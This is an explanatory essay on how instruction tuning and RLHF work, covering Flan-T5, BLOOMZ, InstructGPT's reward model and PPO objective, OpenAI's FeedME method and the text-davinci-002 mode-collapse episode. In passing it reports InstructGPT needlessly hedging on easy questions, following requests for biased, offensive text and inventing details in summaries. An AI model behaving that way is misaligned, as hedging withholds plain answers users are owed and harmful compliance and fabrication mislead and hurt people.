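In October 2022, Google fine-tuned two base models, T5-LM and PaLM, on a much larger collection of 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. The collection combines the FLAN data, P3 and another large set, Super-Natural Instructions, with new material on reasoning, dialogue and programming. Chung and colleagues described the resulting models, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) later tested which parts of the method mattered in *The Flan Collection*.

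Chung and colleagues reported that Flan-PaLM 540B scored 9.4 percentage points higher on average than PaLM 540B, after instruction tuning that used about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. Based on the hardware figures, this tuning would have taken about three hours on all the chips Google used to pretrain PaLM.

The improvement in T5 was larger. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, T5 with 3 billion parameters scored about 26%, barely better than guessing. Flan-T5 XL, the tuned model of the same size, scored 52.4% with examples in the prompt.

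The new training data included chain-of-thought examples, in which the response contains step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Longpre and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one ingredient each time.

| Training data | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, with examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 50.3% | 52.4% | 35.8% |
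| No chain-of-thought data | 47.5% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7% | 41.2% | 32.2% |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4% | 45.8% | 32.3% |
| No prompts with examples | 47.3% | 38.7% | 38.9% |

The chain-of-thought data mattered most on tests that require explicit reasoning, but removing it also lowered MMLU scores by a few points. Reversed tasks, in which the model might receive an answer and have to write the question, raised MMLU scores more than any other component when the prompt had no examples. They made almost no difference on tasks the model had been trained on.

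The last row is the least intuitive. On MMLU, the mixture of prompts with and without examples was better in both settings, though one might expect a model tested without examples to do best if it had trained only on prompts without them. Elsewhere, Longpre and colleagues found that making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot could greatly improve performance without examples. In the reasoning column, however, the score rose when they removed few-shot prompts.

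As the number of training tasks grew, scores on held-out tasks kept rising up to the full 1,836 for every model size except the smallest, while scores on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped. The choice of data also mattered. With no examples in the prompt, the same starting model scored 41.4% on MMLU after tuning on the older FLAN data, 35.6% after Super-Natural Instructions and 46.1% after an extended P3.

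Nearly all these tests have short answers that a program can mark, but many requests to chatbots have no single right answer. OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of models tuned on FLAN or T0 data.

### BLOOMZ and OPT-IML

BLOOMZ extended the method to languages other than English. Muennighoff and colleagues built a dataset in 46 languages, 39% of it in English, and trained BLOOM on it for 13 billion tokens, under 4% of the number used in pretraining. They also tuned a version on English data alone, BLOOMZ-P3, whose scores for completing sentences in other languages were more than 1.5 times BLOOM's. Much of what the model learned from English instructions therefore carried over to languages that appeared only in its pretraining data.

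BLOOMZ was trained mostly on English instructions, even when the passages were in other languages, and it did much better when the instructions were in English. Another checkpoint, BLOOMZ-MT, was also trained on machine-translated instructions. It did better than BLOOMZ on entailment questions with instructions in other languages, but worse on those with English instructions.

Meta tuned OPT on about 2,200 tasks to make OPT-IML. Longpre and colleagues estimated that about 94% of those tasks were also in the Flan collection. *OPT-IML* (2022) reports that tuning significantly improved OPT on four collections of tasks, at both 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. But the tuned models trailed Google's tuned models on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of especially difficult tasks. With examples in the prompt, the largest OPT-IML model scored 47.1% on MMLU, below the 52.4% of a Flan-T5 with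 3 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues suspected that the wording and format of the prompts explained much of the difference, but T5 and OPT also differ in design and pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

### Why Flan-T5 is easy to check

Flan-T5 is among the easiest cases to verify because its starting model, its weights and most of its data are public. Anyone can give the same question to T5-LM and Flan-T5 models of the same size and compare the responses. They can also read the training examples, since Google released the templates and the code that generates the data. With enough hardware, they could tune T5-LM again and check whether the result behaves like Flan-T5. The smaller sizes need fairly little compute.

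The match would not be exact, because Longpre and colleagues ran their experiments on a slightly earlier version of the collection than the one they released. The released version has small improvements to the templates, which could shift a score a little, but it is still clear what kind of training the model had.

Flan-PaLM was tuned on much the same instruction data as Flan-T5, but Google released neither its weights nor PaLM's. Outsiders can therefore inspect the tuning data but must rely on Google's reports of how the tuned model performs. The same is true of the original FLAN. T0 and BLOOMZ are better suited to comparison with Flan-T5 because their developers published the models, prompts and data.

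### When instructions enter pretraining

Pretraining and instruction tuning have always overlapped somewhat. Sanh and colleagues pointed out that the web contains many pages of trivia questions with their answers, so a model trained only to predict web text still gets some direct practice at answering questions.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) made instruction tuning part of pretraining in *GLM-130B*, a project of Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI. They trained a 130-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of Chinese and English. For 95% of the tokens, the model learned to fill in blanks in ordinary text. The other 5% came from 74 datasets that the researchers had rewritten as prompts, much as for T0. They included these prompts in pretraining because they feared that tuning the model afterwards would harm other abilities, such as writing freely.

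That five per cent comes to about 20 billion tokens, which is more than BLOOMZ's entire instruction tuning used and about 80 times as much as FLAN's. Zeng and colleagues call GLM-130B a pre-trained model, which is accurate in that no training followed pretraining, but Longpre and colleagues list it alongside FLAN and T0 in their history of instruction tuning.

If a model was pretrained on entailment datasets, an entailment question does not test it on a new kind of task. Zeng and colleagues therefore reported no English results for tasks with fixed labels, such as entailment, and advised users not to test the model on the 74 datasets.

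The instruction data may also have changed how GLM-130B responded to examples. On BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks, it scored 13.3 without examples and 15.1 with three, while GPT-3 went from 4.4 to 13.2. Zeng and colleagues thought GLM-130B's smaller gain might be partly because their instruction data never included examples in the prompt. That would fit Longpre and colleagues' finding that models need training on prompts both with and without examples. Zeng and colleagues also noted that the model's design could equally be responsible.

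Developers have since begun including instruction data in pretraining. Ai2's 2025 report on its OLMo 2 models lists Flan data in the mixture for the last stage of pretraining. The OLMo 2 base models were therefore trained on many instructions before instruction tuning. For models like these, "base" describes a stage of training, and a good response to a plain instruction no longer shows that a model has been instruction-tuned.

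## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores responses that the model writes itself. Unlike instruction tuning, it can therefore reward an answer that is as good as the example answer but worded differently. The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes this as the widely accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out.

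### The prompts and the labelers

OpenAI needed prompts that read like instructions. Customers rarely sent such prompts to the original GPT-3 engines, so labelers wrote the first ones. OpenAI trained an early supervised model on this material, offered it in the Playground (a web page for trying out models) and collected what customers typed there. OpenAI notified customers that it might train on their prompts. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer.

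| Stage | What the model trained on | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Responses that labelers wrote | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Labelers' rankings of responses | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own responses and their scores | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The demonstrations were less varied than the first total suggests. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training items by changing which examples appeared in the prompt. The demonstrations were also short. Half of those for labeler-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

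OpenAI hired the labelers, about 40 contractors, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and who wrote good responses to delicate prompts. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. About 96% of the data was in English.

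The human feedback for InstructGPT came from a small group of paid workers following OpenAI's instructions. When they judged responses for training, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and avoiding harm. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead.

### From rankings to a score

For each prompt in the second stage, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, most of them from supervised models. Four responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,207 prompts gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

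For one pair, the reward model's loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the one the labeler ranked lower, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler prefers y_w. The full loss averages over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs from ranking K responses, and then over the prompts.

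Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.0. The difference of 1.0 implies a 73% chance that a labeler would prefer the first, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have moved the two scores towards each other. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same losses, because the loss depends only on the difference. The researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

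OpenAI's researchers first trained InstructGPT's reward model on all the pairs of responses shuffled together. The model overfitted in a single pass through the data because each response appeared in several pairs, so the model was in effect trained on it several times. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem and saved computation.

OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. According to the main text of the preprint, the reward model started from the supervised model, but according to an appendix, it started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, such as reading-comprehension tests. The appendix adds that other starting points gave similar results.

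To test how well a reward model predicts people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained each model on data from four of them. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would, but they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

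A reward model also learns its labelers' habits. OpenAI told labelers to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT ended up hedging on easy questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with a claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers favoured cautious answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

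### Training against the score

The third stage trains the model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x′)]

In the formula, π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability assigned by the supervised model it started from. The first E is an average over customers' prompts and the responses that the model in training writes to them. The second E is an average over passages x′ from GPT-3's pretraining data. The weights β and γ scale the second and third terms. InstructGPT used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

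The first term rewards high scores. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the supervised model. The average size of this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty guards against unusual responses that the reward model scores too highly. The third term is ordinary next-token prediction, which the researchers added to protect abilities learned in pretraining.

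The penalty can change which response gets the higher reward. A response with a score of 2.5 and a log-ratio, log(π_RL / π_SFT), of 40 gets a reward of 2.5 − 0.02 × 40 = 1.7. A second response with a score of only 2.0 but a log-ratio of 5 gets a higher reward, 2.0 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.9. A log-ratio of 40 can come from modest changes in the probability of each token. Over a response of 100 tokens, it averages 0.4 per token, which makes each token on average about one and a half times as probable as under the supervised model.

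Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with the penalty coefficient β set to 2. The best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02.

### What PPO does

The objective defines what counts as a better model, but the developer still needs a procedure for changing the weights. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

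The model writes a batch of responses. For each token, PPO then estimates the advantage, A, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a separate network, the value function, which for InstructGPT started as a copy of the reward model. PPO makes the token more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

A large change based on one batch can ruin a model, so PPO removes the incentive to go too far. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of:

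min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenAI set ε to 0.2, so if a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 10%, raising its probability above 12% does not increase the objective any further for this batch. Because the objective uses the smaller of the two expressions, clipping ignores changes only when they would improve the objective, and changes that would worsen it still count in full.

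Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robots, using a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, pulled down by a very low score on one robot.

In InstructGPT, therefore, the clip restrained how much the model changed in each round of training, and the KL penalty restrained its total distance from the supervised model. Training ran for about 500 rounds of 512 responses each, and every prompt came up roughly eight times. For the 175-billion-parameter model, this took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), compared with 4.9 for the supervised baseline and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

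### How this differs from instruction tuning

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust the probabilities of tokens. In instruction tuning, someone supplies a response y*, and every update moves the weights in the direction that increases its log-probability, log π(y* | x). In reinforcement learning, the model generates the response itself, and the update for each token is multiplied by that token's advantage. When the advantage is negative, the update pushes the token's probability down.

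Instruction tuning also sets a target for each token, whereas a reward model scores the whole response and PPO estimates which tokens contributed to that score. For example, the labeler's shopping list for stuffed zucchini starts with zucchini and beef. In supervised training on that list, a model that would start with the onions has a higher loss, but a reward model can give both lists the same score.

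The supervised stage of InstructGPT also showed that people can rate a model's responses more highly even as it gets worse at predicting human-written demonstrations. After one pass through the training demonstrations, the model was already getting worse at predicting the tokens of demonstrations it had not seen, but the researchers trained it for 16 passes because both the reward model's scores and labelers' ratings kept improving.

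Instruction tuning and RLHF are more often used as two stages of one process than as alternatives. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a supervised model trained for two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The supervised model in the published comparisons is a different one, trained for 16 passes, so comparing it with InstructGPT does not strictly show the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

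### What labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labelers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples.

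The prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier models of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. They also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. However, both groups came from the same two suppliers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

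The small model's result shows only how well its responses suited the people judging them, and the model still trailed GPT-3 in other ways. On HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose a passage's ending, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 55.2% without examples, while GPT-3 175B scored 78.1%. OpenAI suggested in its announcement that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out through prompts. That explanation fits these scores better than the idea that RLHF replaces size.

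InstructGPT also improved on measures other than preference. On tasks where a response should use only the information in the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but they weakened this to "more often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. InstructGPT followed harmful instructions too. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but considerably more when instructed to be biased and offensive.

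Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the experiment. On the conference's checklist, the researchers answered "no" when asked whether they had included the code and data needed to reproduce the main results.

### The comparison with FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3 175B, one on the dataset behind FLAN and one on the dataset behind T0, using about 900,000 examples for each. These models are different from Google's FLAN and BigScience's T0, which started from other base models. The supervised baseline in the table is GPT-3 175B trained only on the labelers' demonstrations.

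| First model | Second model | Labelers preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with FLAN data | 78% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with T0 data | 79% |
| InstructGPT | Supervised baseline | 73% |
| GPT-3 with FLAN data | Supervised baseline | 30% |
| GPT-3 with T0 data | Supervised baseline | 27% |

The models compared in the first two rows differ in data as well as method, so the results don't show on their own that RLHF works better than instruction tuning. The FLAN and T0 data mostly cover tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. The researchers estimated that these two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT was trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

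The supervised baseline helps separate the effect of better data from that of the additional training stages. It used the same method as the FLAN and T0 models but beat them about 70% and 73% of the time with roughly 13,000 examples, so its advantage must come mainly from the data. The researchers call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the baseline, which seems to understate the difference. InstructGPT, which added preference data and reinforcement learning, beat the baseline 73% of the time. The better data and the additional stages seem to have mattered by similar amounts.

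This division is only rough. The reward model assumes that all preferences lie on a single scale. If they did, the results against the baseline would imply that InstructGPT beats the FLAN-data model about 87% of the time, but the measured figure was 78%. InstructGPT also used more human data than the baseline, namely the rankings for 33,207 prompts. To test reinforcement learning alone, one would want to compare InstructGPT with a supervised model trained on the responses that labelers ranked highest. The researchers mentioned something close to this only as future work.

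The experiment shows that data for instruction tuning should resemble what users ask for. The FLAN and T0 models did better than GPT-3 did with a plain prompt, and about as well as GPT-3 did with a good set of examples. This agrees with the results for the original FLAN, where tuning often substituted for examples in the prompt.

### Losses on academic tests

RLHF made the model worse at some tasks. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that often need counting or arithmetic), and French-to-English translation.

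| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | RLHF without pretraining data | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

OpenAI called such losses an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a method that made models less capable. The third term of the objective reduces these losses by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. For each response the model wrote, the researchers added eight pretraining examples. When the prompt included examples, this mixture eliminated the loss on SQuAD and most of the loss on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, InstructGPT outperformed GPT-3. Labelers liked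 the responses about as much with the mixture as without it.

Without examples in the prompt, the fix recovered much less of the lost performance. InstructGPT's score on DROP was little more than half of GPT-3's. The supervised baseline's score had fallen almost as far, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. Some of the drop may also come from longer answers, which lose points because the test measures overlap with a short reference answer.

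Strengthening the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler solution, did not remove the losses. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 100 times the usual value, the losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. This may be because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which rarely resemble a reading test, whereas the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. That breadth also has a drawback, as they acknowledged, because pretraining data can reinforce unwanted behaviour.

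### Preference training and checkable answers

By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer training process. Lambert divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Training on preferences no longer requires reinforcement learning, because methods such as DPO train the model directly on the preferred and rejected responses.

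Ai2 trained Tülu 3, released in late 2024, on about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on around 10,000 prompts. The first two datasets were far larger than InstructGPT's. According to Lambert, the preference stage did the most to make the model pleasant to talk to, and the last stage improved skills such as mathematics.

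The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on checkable answers to train its reasoning model R1. It first fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 examples of worked reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers until the results stopped improving. After another supervised stage with about 800,000 examples, a final round of reinforcement learning combined verifiable problems with reward models trained on preferences. The reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model. That share has been growing since then, and Lambert reports that a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

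Preferences remain useful where no program can check the answer, as with tone or how much detail a reader wants. Lambert writes that by 2026 models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. It is harder to say how the leading developers balance preferences with program-checked answers, because they have not published their full training methods.

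## How were OpenAI's models before ChatGPT trained?

OpenAI's customers used different models from the InstructGPT models that Ouyang and colleagues trained with RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, the leading text model on its API at the time, with supervised fine-tuning, partly on model responses that people had rated highly. For most of 2022, researchers commonly assumed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, and some used RLHF to explain the model's behaviour before the mistake came to light in November.

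### An undocumented beta

OpenAI released its first instruction-following models on its API as a beta in January 2021. On its website, it told customers that these "Instruct" models were better at following instructions than the base models, but it did not say how it had trained them. For that reason, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) tested the base model davinci and left the Instruct models out. If OpenAI had trained them on entailment questions, they would have had an unfair advantage in a test meant to present entailment as a new task. OpenAI could also change a beta model at any time, which would make results hard to reproduce.

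The earliest of these models was davinci-instruct-beta. OpenAI later listed it as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which is only the first stage of the InstructGPT method.

### The announcement and its footnote

In its announcement of 27 January 2022, OpenAI called RLHF the "core technique" for training InstructGPT models and described its three stages. OpenAI also said that "these InstructGPT models" had been in beta for more than a year and were now the default on its API. Most readers would conclude that customers were getting models trained with RLHF.

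OpenAI qualified this in a footnote. It said the models on the API were updated versions that used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe in a forthcoming publication. OpenAI did not name the method in the footnote or mention that it involved no reinforcement learning.

Press reports repeated the simpler account. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) described how people had rated the models' responses and said that "the model" was now the API's default. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) said that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 and presented InstructGPT as the new default.

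OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in March, about seven weeks after the announcement, so even the footnote was not written about that model. Researchers had to guess how it was trained. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) used text-davinci-002 and three smaller Instruct models. They assumed these were the models from the InstructGPT paper, but noted that the API did not explicitly identify them as such.

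Their experiment shows how much a wrong assumption about a model's history can matter. They gave each model five pairs of inputs and outputs, such as informal sentences and their formal versions, and asked it to write the instruction for turning each input into its output. They then checked whether a model following that instruction got the right answers.

| Size | Original GPT-3 engine | Instruct model |
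|---|---|---|
| ada | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| babbage | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| curie | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| davinci | 6.5 | 43.6 |

Instructions written by people scored 66.4. Honovich and colleagues concluded that a model needs both large size and training to follow instructions. But the Instruct model in the bottom row is text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a newer base model trained on code as well as text. The other three were older "001" models. The jump from 6.5 to 43.6 may therefore be partly due to the new base model. Testing text-davinci-001, which started from davinci, would have helped separate the two causes.

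In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison, text-davinci-002 came first on accuracy, robustness and fairness. The paper called the model "instruction-tuned", a broad label that proved correct. It also suggested that instruction tuning explained the good results, but that inference is weak because the base model had changed too.

### Mode collapse

On 8 November 2022 the AI company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse* by Janus. It was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and used "mode collapse" to mean a model's strong bias towards particular responses. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept answering that there was no one answer to the question, and often gave a token a probability above 99%. The base model davinci gave much more varied responses.

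When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. With other prompts, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. It was biased even when the prompt described rolls of a fair die, but when the prompt imitated a Python session, its choices were more even than davinci's.

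Janus also tested whether the model was choosing likely tokens too often. If so, raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, should have restored variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. In another test, Janus replaced part of the answer about bugs with a sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance. The model continued from there and still ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real.

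Several sources told Janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, which Janus had given as the explanation for the model's behaviour. RLHF had seemed a good explanation because pretraining rewards a model for spreading probability over all the plausible continuations, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it for concentrating on a few responses that score well. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus apologised for spreading the error and said they had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, none of whom objected. Janus had only just found OpenAI's footnote from January.

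The observations of text-davinci-002 were still valid, but they were now evidence about a different training method. Janus pointed out that models that had been trained with RLHF also showed signs of mode collapse, including an OpenAI summarisation model that kept producing the same template, spelling mistakes included. Reinforcement learning could still cause the problem, but a model could evidently show the same symptoms without it as the final stage of training.

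### The model index

OpenAI finally named the training methods in a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". It gave three methods for the models it called InstructGPT:

| Method | Description | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | davinci-instruct-beta |
| FeedME | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses rated 7 out of 7 | text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 |
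| PPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human comparisons | text-davinci-003 |

These entries come from a Chinese copy of the index on cfanz.cn. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the descriptions of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The index also matched models in OpenAI's papers to models on the API. Its closest match for the 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline was davinci-instruct-beta. It listed no close match for InstructGPT at any of the three sizes. Customers could therefore use a model called InstructGPT, but none that closely matched the reinforcement-learning models that Ouyang and colleagues had evaluated.

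Some accounts date the index to October 2022 and others to November, but the evidence favours late November. Janus knew of nothing from OpenAI on the subject except the footnote when writing the correction, which a post dated 23 November links to. A reply then announced that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models, and cited its entry for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI introduced on 28 November. The October date comes from a discussion more than two years later. An earlier version of the index may have existed without text-davinci-003, but the replies to the correction treat the page as new.

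OpenAI eventually took the index down, although it survives in a web archive. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) cites it as accessed on 15 January 2023, and a copy of OpenAI's models page on the blog Relevancy22 (2023) still linked to it in June. A later copy of that page, OpenAI's *Models*, no longer has a link to it beside the list of open-source models. The copy of the index on cfanz.cn includes a model from March 2023, so it is not the original version, and OpenAI may have changed other entries as well.

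### How FeedME works

FeedME is short for "feedback made easy". The index describes the method only briefly, but its main steps are clear:

1. Labelers write good responses to a set of prompts.
2. Existing models also write responses.
3. Labelers rate the models' responses for overall quality, with 7 as the top score.
4. OpenAI keeps the responses rated 7, combines them with the human demonstrations and fine-tunes a model to reproduce them.

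Suppose five responses to a prompt receive ratings of 7, 7, 6, 4 and 1. The two rated 7 go into the training data, and the model learns to make them more probable. The other three are not used, so the model learns nothing from the difference between the response rated 6 and the one rated 1. With RLHF, it can learn from that difference too.

FeedME updates the model's weights by supervised fine-tuning, but human ratings determine much of what the model learns to copy. It resembles rejection sampling with people in place of the reward model. The term "instruction tuning" leaves out the ratings, and "RLHF" is inaccurate because FeedME does not use reinforcement learning.

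FeedME's supervised training resembles reinforcement learning. It in effect replaces the advantage used in PPO with 1 for a response rated 7 and 0 for any other. Repeatedly sampling responses from a model, having people rate them and training the model on the best would amount to a simple form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. Some researchers call this reinforcement learning, while others find the term confusing for supervised training on selected responses.

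According to OpenAI's index, FeedME used the best responses from all of the company's models, so a model could be trained on responses that other models had written. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said in an exchange quoted under the post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that the responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models.

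Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up traits such as a tendency towards mode collapse by learning to copy their responses. It would then show effects of RLHF without having been trained by reinforcement learning itself. The published information is not enough to tell whether this happened.

### From davinci to text-davinci-003

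The base model changed between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, although the names suggest a single series of improvements. The table combines information from the index and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023).

| Model | Starting point | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 pretraining | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations |
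| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | Training on text and code | None listed; OpenAI called it a base model |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Described as an improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO |

OpenAI grouped the last three under the name GPT-3.5, which it had not used publicly before the index. Until then, outsiders had little reason to think that text-davinci-002 was anything but an adapted GPT-3. The origin of code-davinci-002 is unclear. Fu (2022) and two colleagues traced the history of these models in an essay finished on 11 December 2022. According to a summary, *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, code-davinci-002 very probably did not start from the original davinci.

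Comparing text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, shows what FeedME changed. Most of the comparisons in *Mysteries of mode collapse* use davinci instead, so their results also reflect differences between the two base models. The name "davinci-002" is ambiguous. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* uses it for text-davinci-002, but OpenAI later gave that name to its replacement for the base model davinci.

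### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

After the index was published, comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 looked like a natural way to test RLHF. Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labelers for InstructGPT, described the newer model as a "true" RLHF model and the older one as supervised. When text-davinci-003 came out, Leike wrote that both had the same underlying model, which removes one possible difference between them.

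Differences in training data are a bigger problem for comparing the training methods. OpenAI warned in its model index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even two models trained with the same method might have learned from different data. Text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002, and newer demonstrations or a better selection of prompts could account for some of its improvement.

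It is also unclear which model OpenAI started the reinforcement learning from. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) describes text-davinci-003 as "further trained" with RLHF, which suggests that OpenAI applied PPO to text-davinci-002. The index describes it only as an improvement on text-davinci-002. OpenAI could instead have returned to code-davinci-002, fine-tuned it on new demonstrations and then used PPO. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would then compare two ways of adapting a base model, rather than one model before and after RLHF. If text-davinci-002 was trained on responses from RLHF models, the comparison could also understate the effect of RLHF.

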